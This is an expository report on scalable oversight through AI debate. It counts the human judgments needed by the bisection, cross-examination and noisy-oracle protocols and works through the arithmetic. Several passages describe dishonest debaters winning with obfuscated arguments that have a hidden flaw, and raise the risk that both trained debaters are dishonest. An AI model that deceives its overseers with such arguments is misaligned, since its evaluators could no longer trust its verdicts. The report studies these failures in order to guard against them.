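# How many human judgments AI debate protocols need, per debate and per training run

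## The debate game, the human judge as an oracle, and what is counted

AI safety via debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for people to check. Two AI systems argue over whether an answer is right, a human judge decides which one won, and training rewards the winner. The proposal is part of scalable oversight, the study of how to spread a limited supply of human judgment over a growing amount of machine work. Theorists took an interest because debate resembles the interactive proof, which they had studied for decades. In an interactive proof, a weak checker questions a much stronger party and can still tell whether that party's claim is true.

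*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) motivates the method with a language model that drafts legal contracts. Whether a contract is correct depends on how people read it, and single characters matter, since misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. Training such a model requires labels, which are verdicts on whether a draft is good. If an expert has to read the whole contract, each label requires a full legal review. The hope is that a debate could produce the same label while the expert reads only a sentence or two.

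### The game and its 2018 theorem

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the rules. Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and then the judge names a winner. The game is zero-sum, so each debater simply tries to win. In one example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The complete case for either place is a large tree of points and counterpoints, but the debate follows only one branch, so the judge's job can stay small. The method depends on a claim the paper presents as empirical, that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

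To find out which problems a weak judge could settle, they replaced the human with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the length of the question q. They gave the debaters unlimited computing power. Alone, H can settle the problems in P, the class that polynomial-time algorithms can solve. If Alice may first offer a statement x, the judge can settle any problem of the form "there is an x for which H(q, x) is true". These problems make up NP, the class whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. If Bob may then answer with y, Alice wins only if there is an x such that H(q, x, y) is true for every y. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". When the number of turns may grow polynomially with n, the judge can settle the problems in PSPACE, the class that a computer can solve with a polynomial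 amount of memory, even if solving them takes exponential time. The proof is two lines long because a textbook theorem puts every PSPACE problem into this alternating form.

For example, Alice and Bob might debate how many prime numbers there are below 2ⁿ. Alice states the total and how many of the primes lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob picks that half. They repeat this on the chosen half until, after about n rounds, a single number remains, and the judge tests whether it is prime. For n = 200, the range holds about 10⁶⁰ numbers, but the judge needs only about 200 rounds of addition and subtraction and one primality test.

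The protocol's weak point is that Bob must know the true counts to name the false half. The fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite for finding them takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps, or about 10³⁰ for n = 200, which is more than any real system can run. They presented the complexity results only as analogies and did not expect practical learning algorithms to reach all of PSPACE.

*Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of experiments with human debaters at OpenAI in late 2019, describes a related difficulty, in which a dishonest debater makes up a very large argument with a small flaw in it. The honest opponent may know that the argument is flawed but be unable to locate the flaw, and under rules that accept any unrefuted argument, the dishonest debater wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the same problem as one where a dishonest debater can produce in polynomial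 time an argument that the honest one would need exponential time to refute. A theorem about debaters with unlimited computing power assumes that this difficulty doesn't arise. The theory that began in 2023 therefore requires the honest debater to win with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with no limit.

### Human judgment as an oracle

In the 2018 model the judge is an algorithm, and the model does not count how often that algorithm would have to consult a person. Brown-Cohen and colleagues made this countable by using an oracle, a standard device in complexity theory. An oracle O is a function that takes any question written in l bits and returns one bit, yes or no. An oracle machine is an ordinary step-by-step computation that can also write down a question and receive O's reply in a single step. It receives only the reply, with no information about how the reply was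 produced.

In the intended reading, the machine M is a set of instructions in plain language and O is human judgment. One example is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions are to search the literature, drop studies with clear methodological flaws, and run a particular statistical analysis on the rest. Deciding whether a flaw is "clear" takes judgment, so each study requires a call to the oracle. For the contract, the calls would be questions such as whether a given clause does what the client asked for.

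The transcript of the computation is a string of T bits, one for each step, and its last bit is the final answer. For a language model, the transcript is the text it writes while following the instructions. Each bit depends on only a few earlier ones, or on up to l of them if the step is an oracle call, so someone can check one step without redoing the others. A person who distrusted the whole transcript and had no debaters to help might have to answer as many as T questions, and a debate protocol has to require fewer than that.

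Two simplifications in the model affect any later count of human judgments. Each query counts as one step, whether a person needs ten seconds or an afternoon to answer it, so the number of queries doesn't measure how much time people spend. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also let the oracle represent other outside information, such as search results or camera readings, so some queries need no person.

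A debate protocol consists of three oracle machines: Alice, who argues that the answer is yes; Bob, who disputes this; and the judge. The judge is now a simple procedure that reads messages and can ask the oracle O questions. The protocol succeeds if it meets two guarantees, which are stated using a number c above one half and a number s below it.

- Completeness: if the claim is true and Alice plays honestly, the judge accepts it with probability at least c, whatever Bob does.
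- Soundness: if the claim is false and Bob plays honestly, the judge accepts it with probability at most s, whatever Alice does.

The honest debater has to be efficient, but its opponent may use strategies that take unlimited computation. With c = 1 and s = 0, the honest debater always wins.

Three quantities describe a protocol: the running time of the honest debaters, the running time of the judge, and the number q of oracle queries the judge makes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a debate doubly efficient when the debaters' time is polynomial in n, the judge's time is at most linear in n and in the question length l, and q grows more slowly than n. Ideally q is constant, so a contract of ten thousand pages needs no more queries than one of ten pages. They achieve this when the human answers are exact.

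### Why a single prover is not enough

A second debater doubles the number of AI systems to run, and the classical theory of proofs seems not to need one. The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a randomized polynomial-time checker can verify any PSPACE computation by questioning one all-powerful prover. The PCP theorem goes further for NP by showing that a prover can encode a solution so that a checker who reads three randomly chosen bits has a fair chance of noticing an error.

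Both theorems fail once the computation can call an arbitrary oracle. Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992) proved this for IP = PSPACE in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False*. Their task is to decide whether the oracle answers "yes" to an odd number of the 2ⁿ questions of length n. A polynomial-time checker can ask only a tiny share of these questions. For n = 20 there are 1,048,576 of them, and a checker that asks 1,000 has about a 0.1 percent chance of asking a typical one. Changing the oracle's answer to one question that the checker rarely asks also changes the correct answer to the task. But the prover can send the same messages as before, and the checker behaves differently only in the rare runs where it asks the altered question, so a checker that was right before the change is wrong after it. Chang and colleagues showed that the equality fails in this way for almost all oracles, not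 only contrived ones.

Fortnow, in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory*, did the same for the PCP theorem. The task is to decide whether the oracle answers "yes" to any question of a certain, very large length. A checker who may read only a much shorter piece of the proof cannot identify which question is meant, so the checker can miss a single "yes" being added or removed. Fortnow's explanation is that the classical proofs turn a computation into algebra, with polynomials that spread any local error over many places, and this requires access to the computation's inner structure. He showed that IP = PSPACE does hold for oracles that come with a suitable algebraic extension.

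Developers can ask people for judgments, but they have no formula that produces those judgments. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) observe in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that all earlier theory of debate therefore treats human judgment as a black box. They add that avoiding this would require being able to "read the code" behind human judgment, which they think is implausible.

The most telling result on the number of oracle queries is a recent one from cryptography. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) considers computations of t steps that query a random oracle. It proves that no general method with one prover lets the checker make a number of queries that grows more slowly than t. This holds even if the prover and checker exchange many messages and cheaters are assumed to have limited computing power. The checker therefore saves at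 most a constant factor compared with making all the queries itself.

A competing debater removes the obstacle by taking over the search. In the odd-or-even task, Alice writes down every answer with a running tally. If one answer is false, Bob points to it, and the judge needs to ask only about that one. Russell and Sundaram (1993) proved in *The Relativized Relationship between Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems, IP and PSPACE* that, with any oracle, two competing players and a judge who reads polynomially many bits can decide exactly PSPACE. The 2018 theorem therefore still holds when the oracle is a black box, but the efficient version needed its own proof.

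The case against single provers has an important exception. Some computations are robust, which *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) explains informally as keeping the same output when a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers is wrong. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) proves that one prover is enough for these computations, with a number of queries proportional to σ/ε to keep the chance of accepting a false claim below 2^(−σ). Intuitively, a prover who wants to change the output has to falsify more than a fraction ε of the answers, and random spot checks soon find one. With ε at 5 percent, k independent checks all miss with probability at most 0.95ᵏ, which falls below one in a thousand at k = 135. This calculation covers only the spot checks and ignores the constants of the full proof system. The odd-or-even task is as far from robust as a task can be, and a contract whose meaning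 depends on one comma is not much better. A survey of many studies may well be robust. The argument for two debaters is therefore strongest where a single wrong judgment can overturn the result.

### Four costs that are easy to confuse

"Query" has several meanings in this literature, and a low number under one meaning can go with a very high number under another.

| Cost | One unit | In the contract case |
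|---|---|---|
| Human queries | One question that one person answers for the judge | A lawyer says whether a disputed clause permits subletting |
| Transcript bits read | One bit of the debate that the judge looks at | The disputed clause and Bob's pointer to it |
| Judge computation | One step of the judge's procedure | Finding the clause and comparing the lawyer's answer with Alice's |
| Debaters' predictions | One guess by an AI debater at what a person would answer | Alice's guesses for every clause of the contract |

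The top two rows are the most likely to be confused. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines "debate query complexity" as the smallest number of bits that a judge must inspect to decide a debate correctly, and presents it as a measure of how much human oversight a debate needs. Its model has all-powerful debaters and no oracle for human opinion. The count is a fair measure of human effort if a person reads the bits. If software reads the transcript and passes one question to a person, reading the bits costs the developer almost nothing, and the main expense is having the person answer the question.

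In the formal model, the debaters query the same oracle as the judge, possibly thousands of times, but no person answers the debaters' queries. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a companion essay to the 2023 paper, explains that these queries stand for the AI systems' own guesses about what a human judge would say, and it leaves them out of its count of human judgments. The 2023 paper relies on the same exclusion when it claims that the number of human judgments needed for training equals the number of queries the judge makes. This accounting is reasonable as long as the guesses are good, and the essay concedes that assuming very accurate guesses may overestimate the systems' abilities.

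The rest of this report focuses on human queries because cheaper computing does not reduce the number needed. The other three quantities still matter when a protocol saves queries by greatly increasing one of them. Li and colleagues give the example of an argument that splits each claim into q sub-claims (q here is a width, not a number of queries) and repeats this through d levels. Doubly-efficient debate can settle the argument with a single query to the human oracle, but the running time still grows as qᵈ, which they call infeasible in most cases.

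## When human judgments are exact: one question settles a debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed two protocols for the case where every question has one answer, which stays the same no matter who is asked or when. In both, the judge puts at most one question to a person, however long the task is. They present both as a warm-up for the case where answers are noisy. Both protocols rely on the fact that a computation is a chain of small steps, so a wrong result must come from a wrong step. The bisection protocol finds that step by repeatedly halving the chain. In the cross-examination protocol, Alice writes out every step and Bob points to the wrong one.

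### Bisection

Bisection works with configurations, which are complete snapshots of the computation at one moment: the contents of memory, the machine's position in it, and its internal state. The instructions determine each configuration from the one before, but when a step includes a question to a person, the next configuration also depends on the answer. T is the number of steps, and S is the size of a configuration in bits.

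Alice first states a final configuration in which the answer is yes, claiming that T steps lead to it from the input. In each round she states the configuration halfway through the disputed stretch, Bob replies with one bit to choose which half he disputes, and the debate continues on that half. (The rules printed in the 2023 version continue on the other half, which must be a slip, since the proof needs the disputed one.) After log₂ T rounds the stretch is a single step. The judge checks that Alice's configurations are well formed and that the remaining step follows the instructions. If that step is a human question, the judge asks a person and compares the reply with Alice's.

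If Alice is honest and her claim is true, she runs the task once and reports the real configurations. Every stretch she defends is correct, down to the last step, so Bob cannot win no matter what he chooses.

If the claim is false, the first disputed stretch is false, and Bob can ensure that each later one is too. Whatever middle configuration Alice states, at least one half of the stretch is false, because if both were correct, the whole stretch would be correct. Bob reruns the computation from the start of the stretch to the middle. If his configuration differs from Alice's, he disputes the first half, and otherwise he disputes the second. After the last round, the disputed stretch is a single false step, which the judge rejects.

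The halving is a standard technique in proofs about PSPACE, and the 2018 debate about counting primes also used it. Here, though, Bob only has to rerun a computation that Alice has run.

Theorem 5.1 of the paper states that the number of human queries is constant, each honest debater needs time O(T log T), and the judge needs time O(S log T), where O(...) means "at most a fixed multiple of". The log T factor in the debaters' time comes from tracking the machine's position. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this with the best known method with a single prover and no oracle, whose running time grows with S² instead of S. In the version published at the ICML conference in 2024, they list the 2018 protocol as needing a number of human judgments that grows polynomially with T.

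### A task of a million steps

The theorem gives only rates of growth, so the sizes in this example are invented. The task has T = 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 steps and a configuration of S = 4,096 bits. Of the steps, 500 are questions put to a human, each l = 1,024 bits long, or about 130 characters. Alice runs the task correctly except at step 700,000, where she records a "yes" that a person would not have given, and the error carries through to the final answer.

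| Round | Stretch in dispute | Alice's middle configuration | Half Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1,048,576 | At 524,288: correct | Later |
| 2 | 524,288 to 1,048,576 | At 786,432: wrong | Earlier |
| 3 | 524,288 to 786,432 | At 655,360: correct | Later |
| 4 | 655,360 to 786,432 | At 720,896: wrong | Earlier |
| 5 | 655,360 to 720,896 | At 688,128: correct | Later |
| ... | ... | ... | ... |
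| 20 | 699,998 to 700,000 | At 699,999: correct | Later |

The configuration at step 699,999 contains the question, and the one at step 700,000 contains Alice's "yes". The judge sends the question to a person, who says no, and Bob wins. If the disputed step had been ordinary rule-following, the judge would have carried it out without asking anyone.

Bob reruns 524,288 + 262,144 + ... + 1 steps, just under T in total. Alice writes 20 middle configurations and a final one, which comes to 21 × 4,096 = 86,016 bits. The judge reads all of these bits and Bob's 20.

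Without a debate, people would have to answer all 500 questions to check the task. Random sampling hardly helps, since they would have to answer 475 of them for a 95 percent chance of including the false one. Debate reduces the number to one because Bob knows where to look.

Bisection is less effective at reducing how much the judge reads. If configurations were larger than about 50,000 bits (1,048,576 divided by 21), or some 6,000 characters of text, the judge would read more than the T bits of the whole transcript, though there would still be at most one human query.

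### Pointing to one step

The second protocol (Theorem 5.3) removes the dependence on memory. It belongs to a family called debate with cross-examination, in which participants may also question separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate with each other, and the judge may read selected parts of the debate instead of all of it.

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, describe the problem that led them to cross-examination in their experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater would make an ambiguous statement early on and later choose whichever meaning helped. Their remedy was to save a copy of the debater at the moment of the statement, so that the opponent could question it without revealing where the debate had gone since. With a language model, a developer can get such a copy by asking the same model again with the earlier messages removed. When human answers are exact,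 however, the protocol needs only the selective reading, and has three moves:

1. Alice writes the whole transcript of the computation, ending in "yes".
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and lists the earlier bits on which it depends.
3. The judge reads those bits and checks the step, asking a person if the step is a human question. Alice wins if the step is correct.

If the claim is true, Alice writes the true transcript and every step passes. If it is false, the true transcript ends in "no", so Alice's must differ from it somewhere. Bob runs the task himself and names the first step where the two transcripts differ. Every earlier step is correct, so the disputed step fails the check.

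Bob has to choose the first difference because the judge checks each step against Alice's own earlier bits. Suppose Alice wrongly records that a lawyer would read clause 212 of a contract as permitting subletting, and then reasons correctly from there. Her conclusion is false but follows from what she wrote, so Bob loses if he disputes it. He has to dispute the reading of clause 212 instead.

The proof also assumes that Bob lists the right earlier bits. A dishonest Bob could make a sound step look wrong by listing others, so the judge needs an independent way to tell which bits the step uses. One textbook solution is to rewrite the instructions so that the positions each step uses depend only on the step's number, which lengthens the computation by a factor of about log T.

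Honest debaters again need time O(T log T). The judge's time falls to O(l log T), where l is the length of a question. In the example, Bob needs 20 bits to name one of the 2²⁰ steps, and 20 more for each of up to 1,024 earlier positions. With the bits at those positions, the judge reads about 21,500 bits if the step is a human question, and fewer than 100 if it is an ordinary step that depends on three earlier bits. (In their later work on reading costs, Brown-Cohen and colleagues bring this down to about log₂ of the size of the computation, in a model without a human oracle.)

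| For the example task | Bisection | Pointing to one step |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 20 | 1 |
| Alice writes | 86,016 bits | 1,048,576 bits |
| Judge reads | 86,036 bits | At most about 21,500 bits |
| Human queries | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |

### When Alice also proposes the solution

Both protocols start from fixed instructions, such as a plan for reviewing the research on caffeine and learning. Often the user has only a question and wants the AI system to find the plan too. Theorem 7.1 covers this case. Alice first states a witness w, which is a proposed solution and whatever is needed to justify it. The debaters then use the point-to-one-step protocol on the instructions for checking w. In the caffeine example, w is a research plan with a justification for each part, and the instructions are to confirm that every part is clearly correct and then carry out the plan. Brown-Cohen and colleagues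 consider these problems arguably the most important for safety, because they include an AI system proposing a plan and arguing that it will have the desired effect.

The proof takes one more line. If a valid witness exists and Alice states it, the check returns "yes" and she wins as before. If none exists, the check fails for any witness she proposes, and Bob wins as before. The human still answers at most one question. The theorem gives the debaters' time as O(T), but its proof refers back to Theorem 5.3, so the bound should be O(T log T).

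The theorem assumes that the honest Alice already has the witness, and its bound excludes the time she needs to find it. If a good plan exists but Alice cannot find it, she loses even though the true answer is yes. A verdict against her therefore shows that her plan failed, but it shows that no good plan exists only if she would have found one.

### Predicting the human answers

One human answer is enough only because the debaters predict all the others, and the theorems assume they always predict correctly. In the example, each debater has to predict 500 answers, so even a small error rate can easily break that assumption.

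Suppose Alice is honest and predicts each answer correctly 99 percent of the time, with independent mistakes. The chance that all 500 are right is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent. So almost all of her transcripts contain a wrong step, and she loses the debate if Bob finds one, even if it makes no difference to her conclusion. To write a transcript with no wrong steps 95 percent of the time, she can be wrong on only about one question in 10,000.

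Bob has a similar problem. Suppose a dishonest Alice hides one false answer at question 250, and Bob is also right 99 percent of the time. If he points to the first answer he disagrees with, he finds the real error in only about 8 percent of debates, because he usually stops earlier at a correct answer. He might do much better by pointing to the answer he doubts most. But if both debaters are copies of one model, they may make the same mistakes, and then neither sends the wrong answer to a person. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether their results can hold when the debaters have only an approximately correct oracle.

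*How to Avoid Debate* makes the related objection that debate needs two equally able models, one of them truthful, and that both conditions may fail in practice. Unequal ability is a limited problem here, because an honest debater that can run the task and predict the answers beats even an opponent with unlimited computing power. The possible lack of a truthful debater is more serious. The theorems establish that an honest strategy wins, but training still has to produce a debater that follows it. If both debaters are dishonest, the theorems do not apply to the verdict.

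The debate may be unnecessary once Alice has written everything out. Barnes and Christiano had already remarked that, with enough computing power to check every step, both debaters could write complete proofs and a model trained to imitate a human could check them. Reaching a verdict would then take no human answers. Bob does much the same job as this model, except that he is rewarded for finding errors and a person makes the final judgment on the step he names. The person's answer corrects any false alarm Bob raises, but an error he misses stays in, as it would if the model missed it.

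### Writing the whole argument out

The other condition is that the debaters can produce reasoning that people could check in full, given enough time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a "key requirement, and limitation" of their results.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers whether such reasoning always exists. According to the extended Church-Turing thesis, a standard computer can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgment and the AI's reasoning are both computations, so a version of that reasoning in human-checkable steps should be at most polynomially longer than the original. But a polynomial increase can still be enormous. The essay gives the example of a hypothetical model that has condensed its training data into quick rules of thumb, which let it solve a problem in t steps when the human-checkable version takes about t¹⁰⁰. Even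 if t is only 2, the human-checkable version takes about 10³⁰ steps.

Barnes and Christiano reached a similar limit from their experiments. They argue that experts are justified in being 90 percent confident about far more claims than they could prove step by step to a layperson in a reasonable time. Experts use concepts that shorten their reasoning, and they may trust those concepts because of long experience that is hard to write down as an argument. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with polynomial-time debaters, one can trust only conclusions in MA, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have a polynomial-length written proof that a fast randomized checker can verify. The 2023 protocols stay within this limit. They greatly reduce the human work needed to check a written argument, but they don't extend debate to claims that lack one.

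The 2023 rules require a debater to answer every plausible objection in advance. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the protocols' designers, calls this "a significant sacrifice relative to recursive debate", in which the debaters expand only the part of an argument that they dispute. The paper's example is a large change to a piece of software. The reviewing debater says that a function returns the wrong value, the coding debater traces the function, and the dispute narrows to one call to a library and then to which version of the library the live system uses. A person can look that up quickly. Under the 2023 rules, the coding debater would have had to document the library version in advance, along with an answer to every other plausible objection to every part of the code.

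The companion essay estimates how much writing recursion would save. Suppose an AI system's reasoning has t steps, and each needs another t steps to explain to a person. The full written argument has t² steps, but debaters who expand only the disputed step write about 2t. For t = 1,000, that is about 2,000 steps instead of a million. But the simple version of this idea fails because a dishonest Alice can again use the tactic from the 2019 experiments, a large argument with a flaw that Bob cannot locate. The essay concludes that the 2023 protocols are not useful when the full argument is too long to write, even if the AI system's own reasoning is short. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ended their paper by asking whether some intermediate model could do without the written argument and still give the honest debater an efficient way to win.

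## When human judgments are noisy: a constant number of questions, and how large it is

The protocols for exact answers work because Bob can point to a wrong one, but when people disagree, there may be no wrong answer. If half of all lawyers would read a clause as permitting subletting, Alice can record either reading, and a lawyer who checks it will agree with her half the time. Suppose a task contains 20 questions that divide people evenly, and its conclusion is "yes" only if all 20 answers are "yes". If people actually answered the questions, that would happen about once in a million runs (1 in 2²⁰). But Alice can write down "yes" as a plausible answer to all 20, and Bob cannot show that any of them is false.

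Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore model human judgment as a stochastic oracle. Each question has a fixed probability of "yes", and the oracle draws a fresh answer with that probability every time someone asks. In the conference version of their paper, they interpret a draw as asking a randomly chosen person for an opinion. They point out that developers already model ratings this way in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of training language models on people's comparisons of the models' outputs. The oracle model doesn't distinguish a question on which informed people disagree from one on which nobody knows the answer, and they leave that distinction to future work.

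When answers are random, the same instructions can end in "yes" on one run and "no" on the next, so the debate is now about the probability of "yes". The correct answer to a task is "yes" if this probability is above 2/3 and "no" if it is below 1/3. The theorem does not cover tasks in between. Alice claims the probability is at least 2/3, and Bob disputes this.

### The protocol step by step

The protocol behind Theorem 6.2 goes through the T steps of the task in order. Each step is one round:

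1. Alice states a probability that the next bit of the transcript is 1, given the earlier bits on which it depends. If the step is a human question, this is her estimate of the share of people who would say yes. If it is an ordinary step, the instructions determine the bit, so an honest Alice states 0 or 1.
2. Alice and Bob together draw a random number z between 0 and 1.
3. Alice writes 1 as the next bit if z is no larger than her stated probability, and 0 otherwise.
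4. Bob may abort. By doing so he disputes the probability that Alice stated in this round, and the debate stops.

If Bob never aborts, the judge takes the last bit of the transcript as the verdict without asking anyone. If Bob aborts at an ordinary step, the judge carries out that step, also without asking anyone. If Bob aborts at a human question, the judge asks that one question r = 192 D² ln 100 times and calculates the share of "yes" answers. Alice wins if the share is within 1/(4D) of her stated probability, and otherwise Bob wins. The tolerance parameter D is 150K rounded up, where K measures how sensitive the task is to small changes in human opinion.

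For the joint draw, each debater supplies a number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop the whole part. For example, 0.62 and 0.75 add to 1.37, which becomes 0.37. If one debater picks uniformly at random and neither knows the other's number, the result is uniformly random no matter how the other debater picks. Cross-examination keeps the numbers secret because each comes from a separate copy of a debater that has not seen the other number.

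The draw stops Alice from choosing convenient answers. In the task with 20 evenly divided questions, an honest Alice states a probability of 1/2 each time, and the draws make all 20 answers "yes" in only about one in a million debates. To get that result more often, she has to overstate a probability, which Bob can dispute and people can check.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the protocol with the review of research on caffeine and learning, whose instructions exclude any study with a clear methodological flaw. Alice does the review, quoting the relevant text from each study. At one study she states a probability of 3/4 that a person would find a clear flaw. If the draw gives 0.37, which is below 3/4, the transcript records a flaw and she leaves the study out. Suppose Bob expects only 40 percent of people to see a flaw, and aborts. The judge then asks human raters whether this study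 has a clear flaw, without asking them whether caffeine helps students learn, and Alice wins the whole debate if close to three quarters of them see one.

With K = 1, D is 150 and the permitted difference is 1/600, so a debater's claim that 75 percent of raters see a flaw counts as "close" only if the true share is between 74.83 and 75.17 percent. If the true share is 76 percent, the debater will almost certainly lose.

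### Why small errors matter, and what K measures

The judge can only check a stated probability approximately, so a dishonest Alice can make small errors that go undetected and add up over a long task. For example, suppose a checklist of 1,000 items ends in "yes" only if a randomly chosen person approves each item. If each item has a 99.89 percent chance of approval, the whole list passes with probability 0.9989¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 33.3 percent. That is just under a third, so the correct answer is "no". If Alice states 100 percent for every item, the list always passes and the answer is reversed. Each stated probability is off by only 0.11 percentage points, so a judge who tolerates errors of one percentage point would never catch her. In general, errors of order 1/T at each of T steps can change the final probability by an amount that doesn't shrink as T grows.

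The theorem deals with this through the Lipschitz constant K. A task has constant K if changing each human answer probability by at most δ changes the probability of a final "yes" by at most Kδ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain the condition with two statistics about a population in which each person answers a yes-or-no question. Small errors in the answers barely affect the average, but a single error reverses whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even. If each of 100 people has an independent 1 percent chance of error, the odd-or-even result is wrong about 43 percent of the time. They argue that asking for a result this fragile is almost meaningless, even with real human answers to every question.

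The paper doesn't work out K for particular tasks, but three simple cases show the range:

- *One judgment.* The instructions are to ask one person and report the answer. The final probability is the same as the answer probability, so K = 1.
- *All of m judgments.* The instructions end in "yes" only if m people all say yes, and each is almost certain to. If each probability falls from 1 to 1 − δ, the final probability falls to (1 − δ)ᵐ, which is close to 1 − mδ when δ is small. So K is about m.
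- *A large majority vote with two thirds in favour.* The vote almost always ends in "yes". To make it almost always end in "no", support has to fall to just under one half, which is a drop of about 1/6. A drop of 1/6 in the answers therefore changes the final probability by about 1, and K is about 6.

A question's influence is the difference between the chance of a final "yes" if its answer is "yes" and the chance if its answer is "no". For small changes, the final probability moves by at most δ times the sum of all the influences. If the caffeine review has 40 questions about flaws, and each has an influence of 5 percentage points on the conclusion, the sum is 40 × 0.05 = 2, so K behaves like 2 for small changes.

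A low K limits the total influence, but a single question can still have most of it. If a task contains one decisive judgment and 10,000 that hardly matter, random spot checks will probably miss a lie about the decisive one.

### Why the honest debater wins at least three times in five

Theorem 6.2 guarantees that Alice wins with probability at least 3/5 if her claim is true and she is honest, and at most 2/5 if her claim is false and Bob is honest. Both halves of the proof compare the debate with a run of the same instructions on a slightly different oracle.

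An honest debater estimates each probability from 192 D² ln(100T) predicted human answers per step. The estimate is then within 1/(8D) of the truth, except with probability 1/(50T). Over all T steps, the chance of any larger error is at most 1/50. The judge uses fewer samples because it checks only one step, and its estimate is within 1/(8D) of the truth with probability at least 49/50.

Suppose first that the claim is true and Alice is honest. If Bob aborts, her stated probability and the judge's estimate are each within 1/(8D) of the true probability, so they differ by less than 1/(4D), and she wins with probability at least 49/50. If Bob never aborts, the transcript is a run of the instructions with Alice's stated probabilities in place of the true ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the stated probabilities as a replacement oracle that differs from the true oracle by less than 1/D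 on every question. By the definition of K, the replacement lowers the chance of a final "yes" by less than K/D, which is at most 1/150.

Bob might let the debate run while the draws go against Alice and abort once they favour her. This timing gains him very little, because Alice still wins at least 49 times in 50 after he aborts. The proof makes this precise by working backwards from the last step and bounding his gain from stopping at each one. Alice's chance of winning is at least (2/3 − 1/150) × (49/50)², or about 0.634. One factor of 49/50 covers Bob's gain from aborting, and the other covers Alice's own estimation errors.

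Now suppose the claim is false and Bob is honest. He aborts whenever Alice's stated probability differs from his estimate by 1/(2D) or more. The result depends on how far her number is from the truth:

- If it is off by 3/(4D) or more, Bob almost always aborts and the human answers almost always go against her. Her chance of winning is below 1/25.
- If it is off by at least 3/(8D) but less than 3/(4D), Bob may or may not abort. If he does, she wins with probability below 1/50. If he doesn't, her number is still within 1/D of the truth.
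- If it is off by less than 3/(8D), Bob almost always lets it pass. He aborts by mistake with probability at most 1/(50T).

Alice therefore loses the debate if she tells large lies. If she tells only small lies, the transcript is again a run on a replacement oracle within 1/D of the true one, and it ends in "yes" with probability below 1/3 + 1/150. Adding 1/25 for lies that escape detection and 1/50 for Bob's mistaken aborts over the whole debate brings the bound to exactly 2/5.

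The argument assumes that the replacement oracle can distinguish between different occasions when the same question is asked, though the paper doesn't state this explicitly. The oracle has to do this because Alice may state different probabilities for the same question at different points in the debate, or after different earlier answers, while an oracle as the paper defines it has only one probability per question. It can do so if each question includes a record of how the debate reached it, and K then has to hold for oracles that treat each occasion separately. The calculations of the three values of K above allow for this.

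### Millions of answers to one question

In the slides for their conference talk, Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the cost of human judgment as one of the main challenges for debate theory, and they call for "tight quantitative bounds" on the number of queries. The paper's overview table gives O(1), a constant, for both exact and noisy judgments. For exact judgments the constant is 1. For noisy judgments the printed protocol allows anyone to calculate it:

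- For K = 1, D = 150 and D² = 22,500. The judge asks 192 × 22,500 × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million human queries.
- For K = 6, D = 900 and D² = 810,000. The judge asks 192 × 810,000 × 4.605 ≈ 716 million human queries.

Each query asks a randomly chosen person the same question, whether this study has this flaw. The second figure is about twice the population of the United States. Neither number grows with the length of the task, so a review of a million studies would need no more answers than a review of a hundred if K stayed the same. But a developer who reads "a constant amount of human judgment" would probably not expect the constant to be this large.

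The simple alternative to a debate is to carry out the instructions once with real people, which gives the correct verdict with probability above 2/3, slightly better than the 3/5 the debate guarantees. With K = 1, the protocol as printed needs fewer human answers than this only if the task contains more than 19.9 million human questions, whereas the example task with exact answers had 500.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' general condition is that the debate saves work only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T, because the number of human queries grows as K². K is at most about T for any task of T steps, so the theorem formally applies to every task. When K is close to T, however, the judge asks on the order of T² questions.

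The checklist fails this test. For a list of m near-certain judgments, K is about m, so the debate needs some multiple of m² answers when m would be enough without it. A contract that is acceptable only if each of its 500 clauses is acceptable is such a list. At K = 500, the printed formula gives about 5 trillion human queries, compared with 500 without debate. This is a serious limitation because contracts are the paper's motivating example, and a single bad clause can ruin a contract.

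### How much of the bound is slack

The figure of 19.9 million is a loose upper bound. A poll of that size on a question with 75 percent support has a typical error of about 0.01 percentage points, while the proof needs an error below 0.08. Two changes reduce the figure without altering the protocol's design.

The first is a better inequality. The paper uses 2e^(−s²N/3) to bound the chance that the average of N answers is wrong by s or more. The judge needs s = 1/(8D) and a failure probability of 1/50. Setting the bound equal to 1/50 gives N = 3 × 64 × D² × ln 100, which is where the 192 comes from. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result for averages of yes-or-no answers, gives the stronger bound 2e^(−2s²N). Its exponent is six times as large, so the judge needs one sixth as many answers, or 32 D² ln 100, which is about 3.3 million for K = 1.

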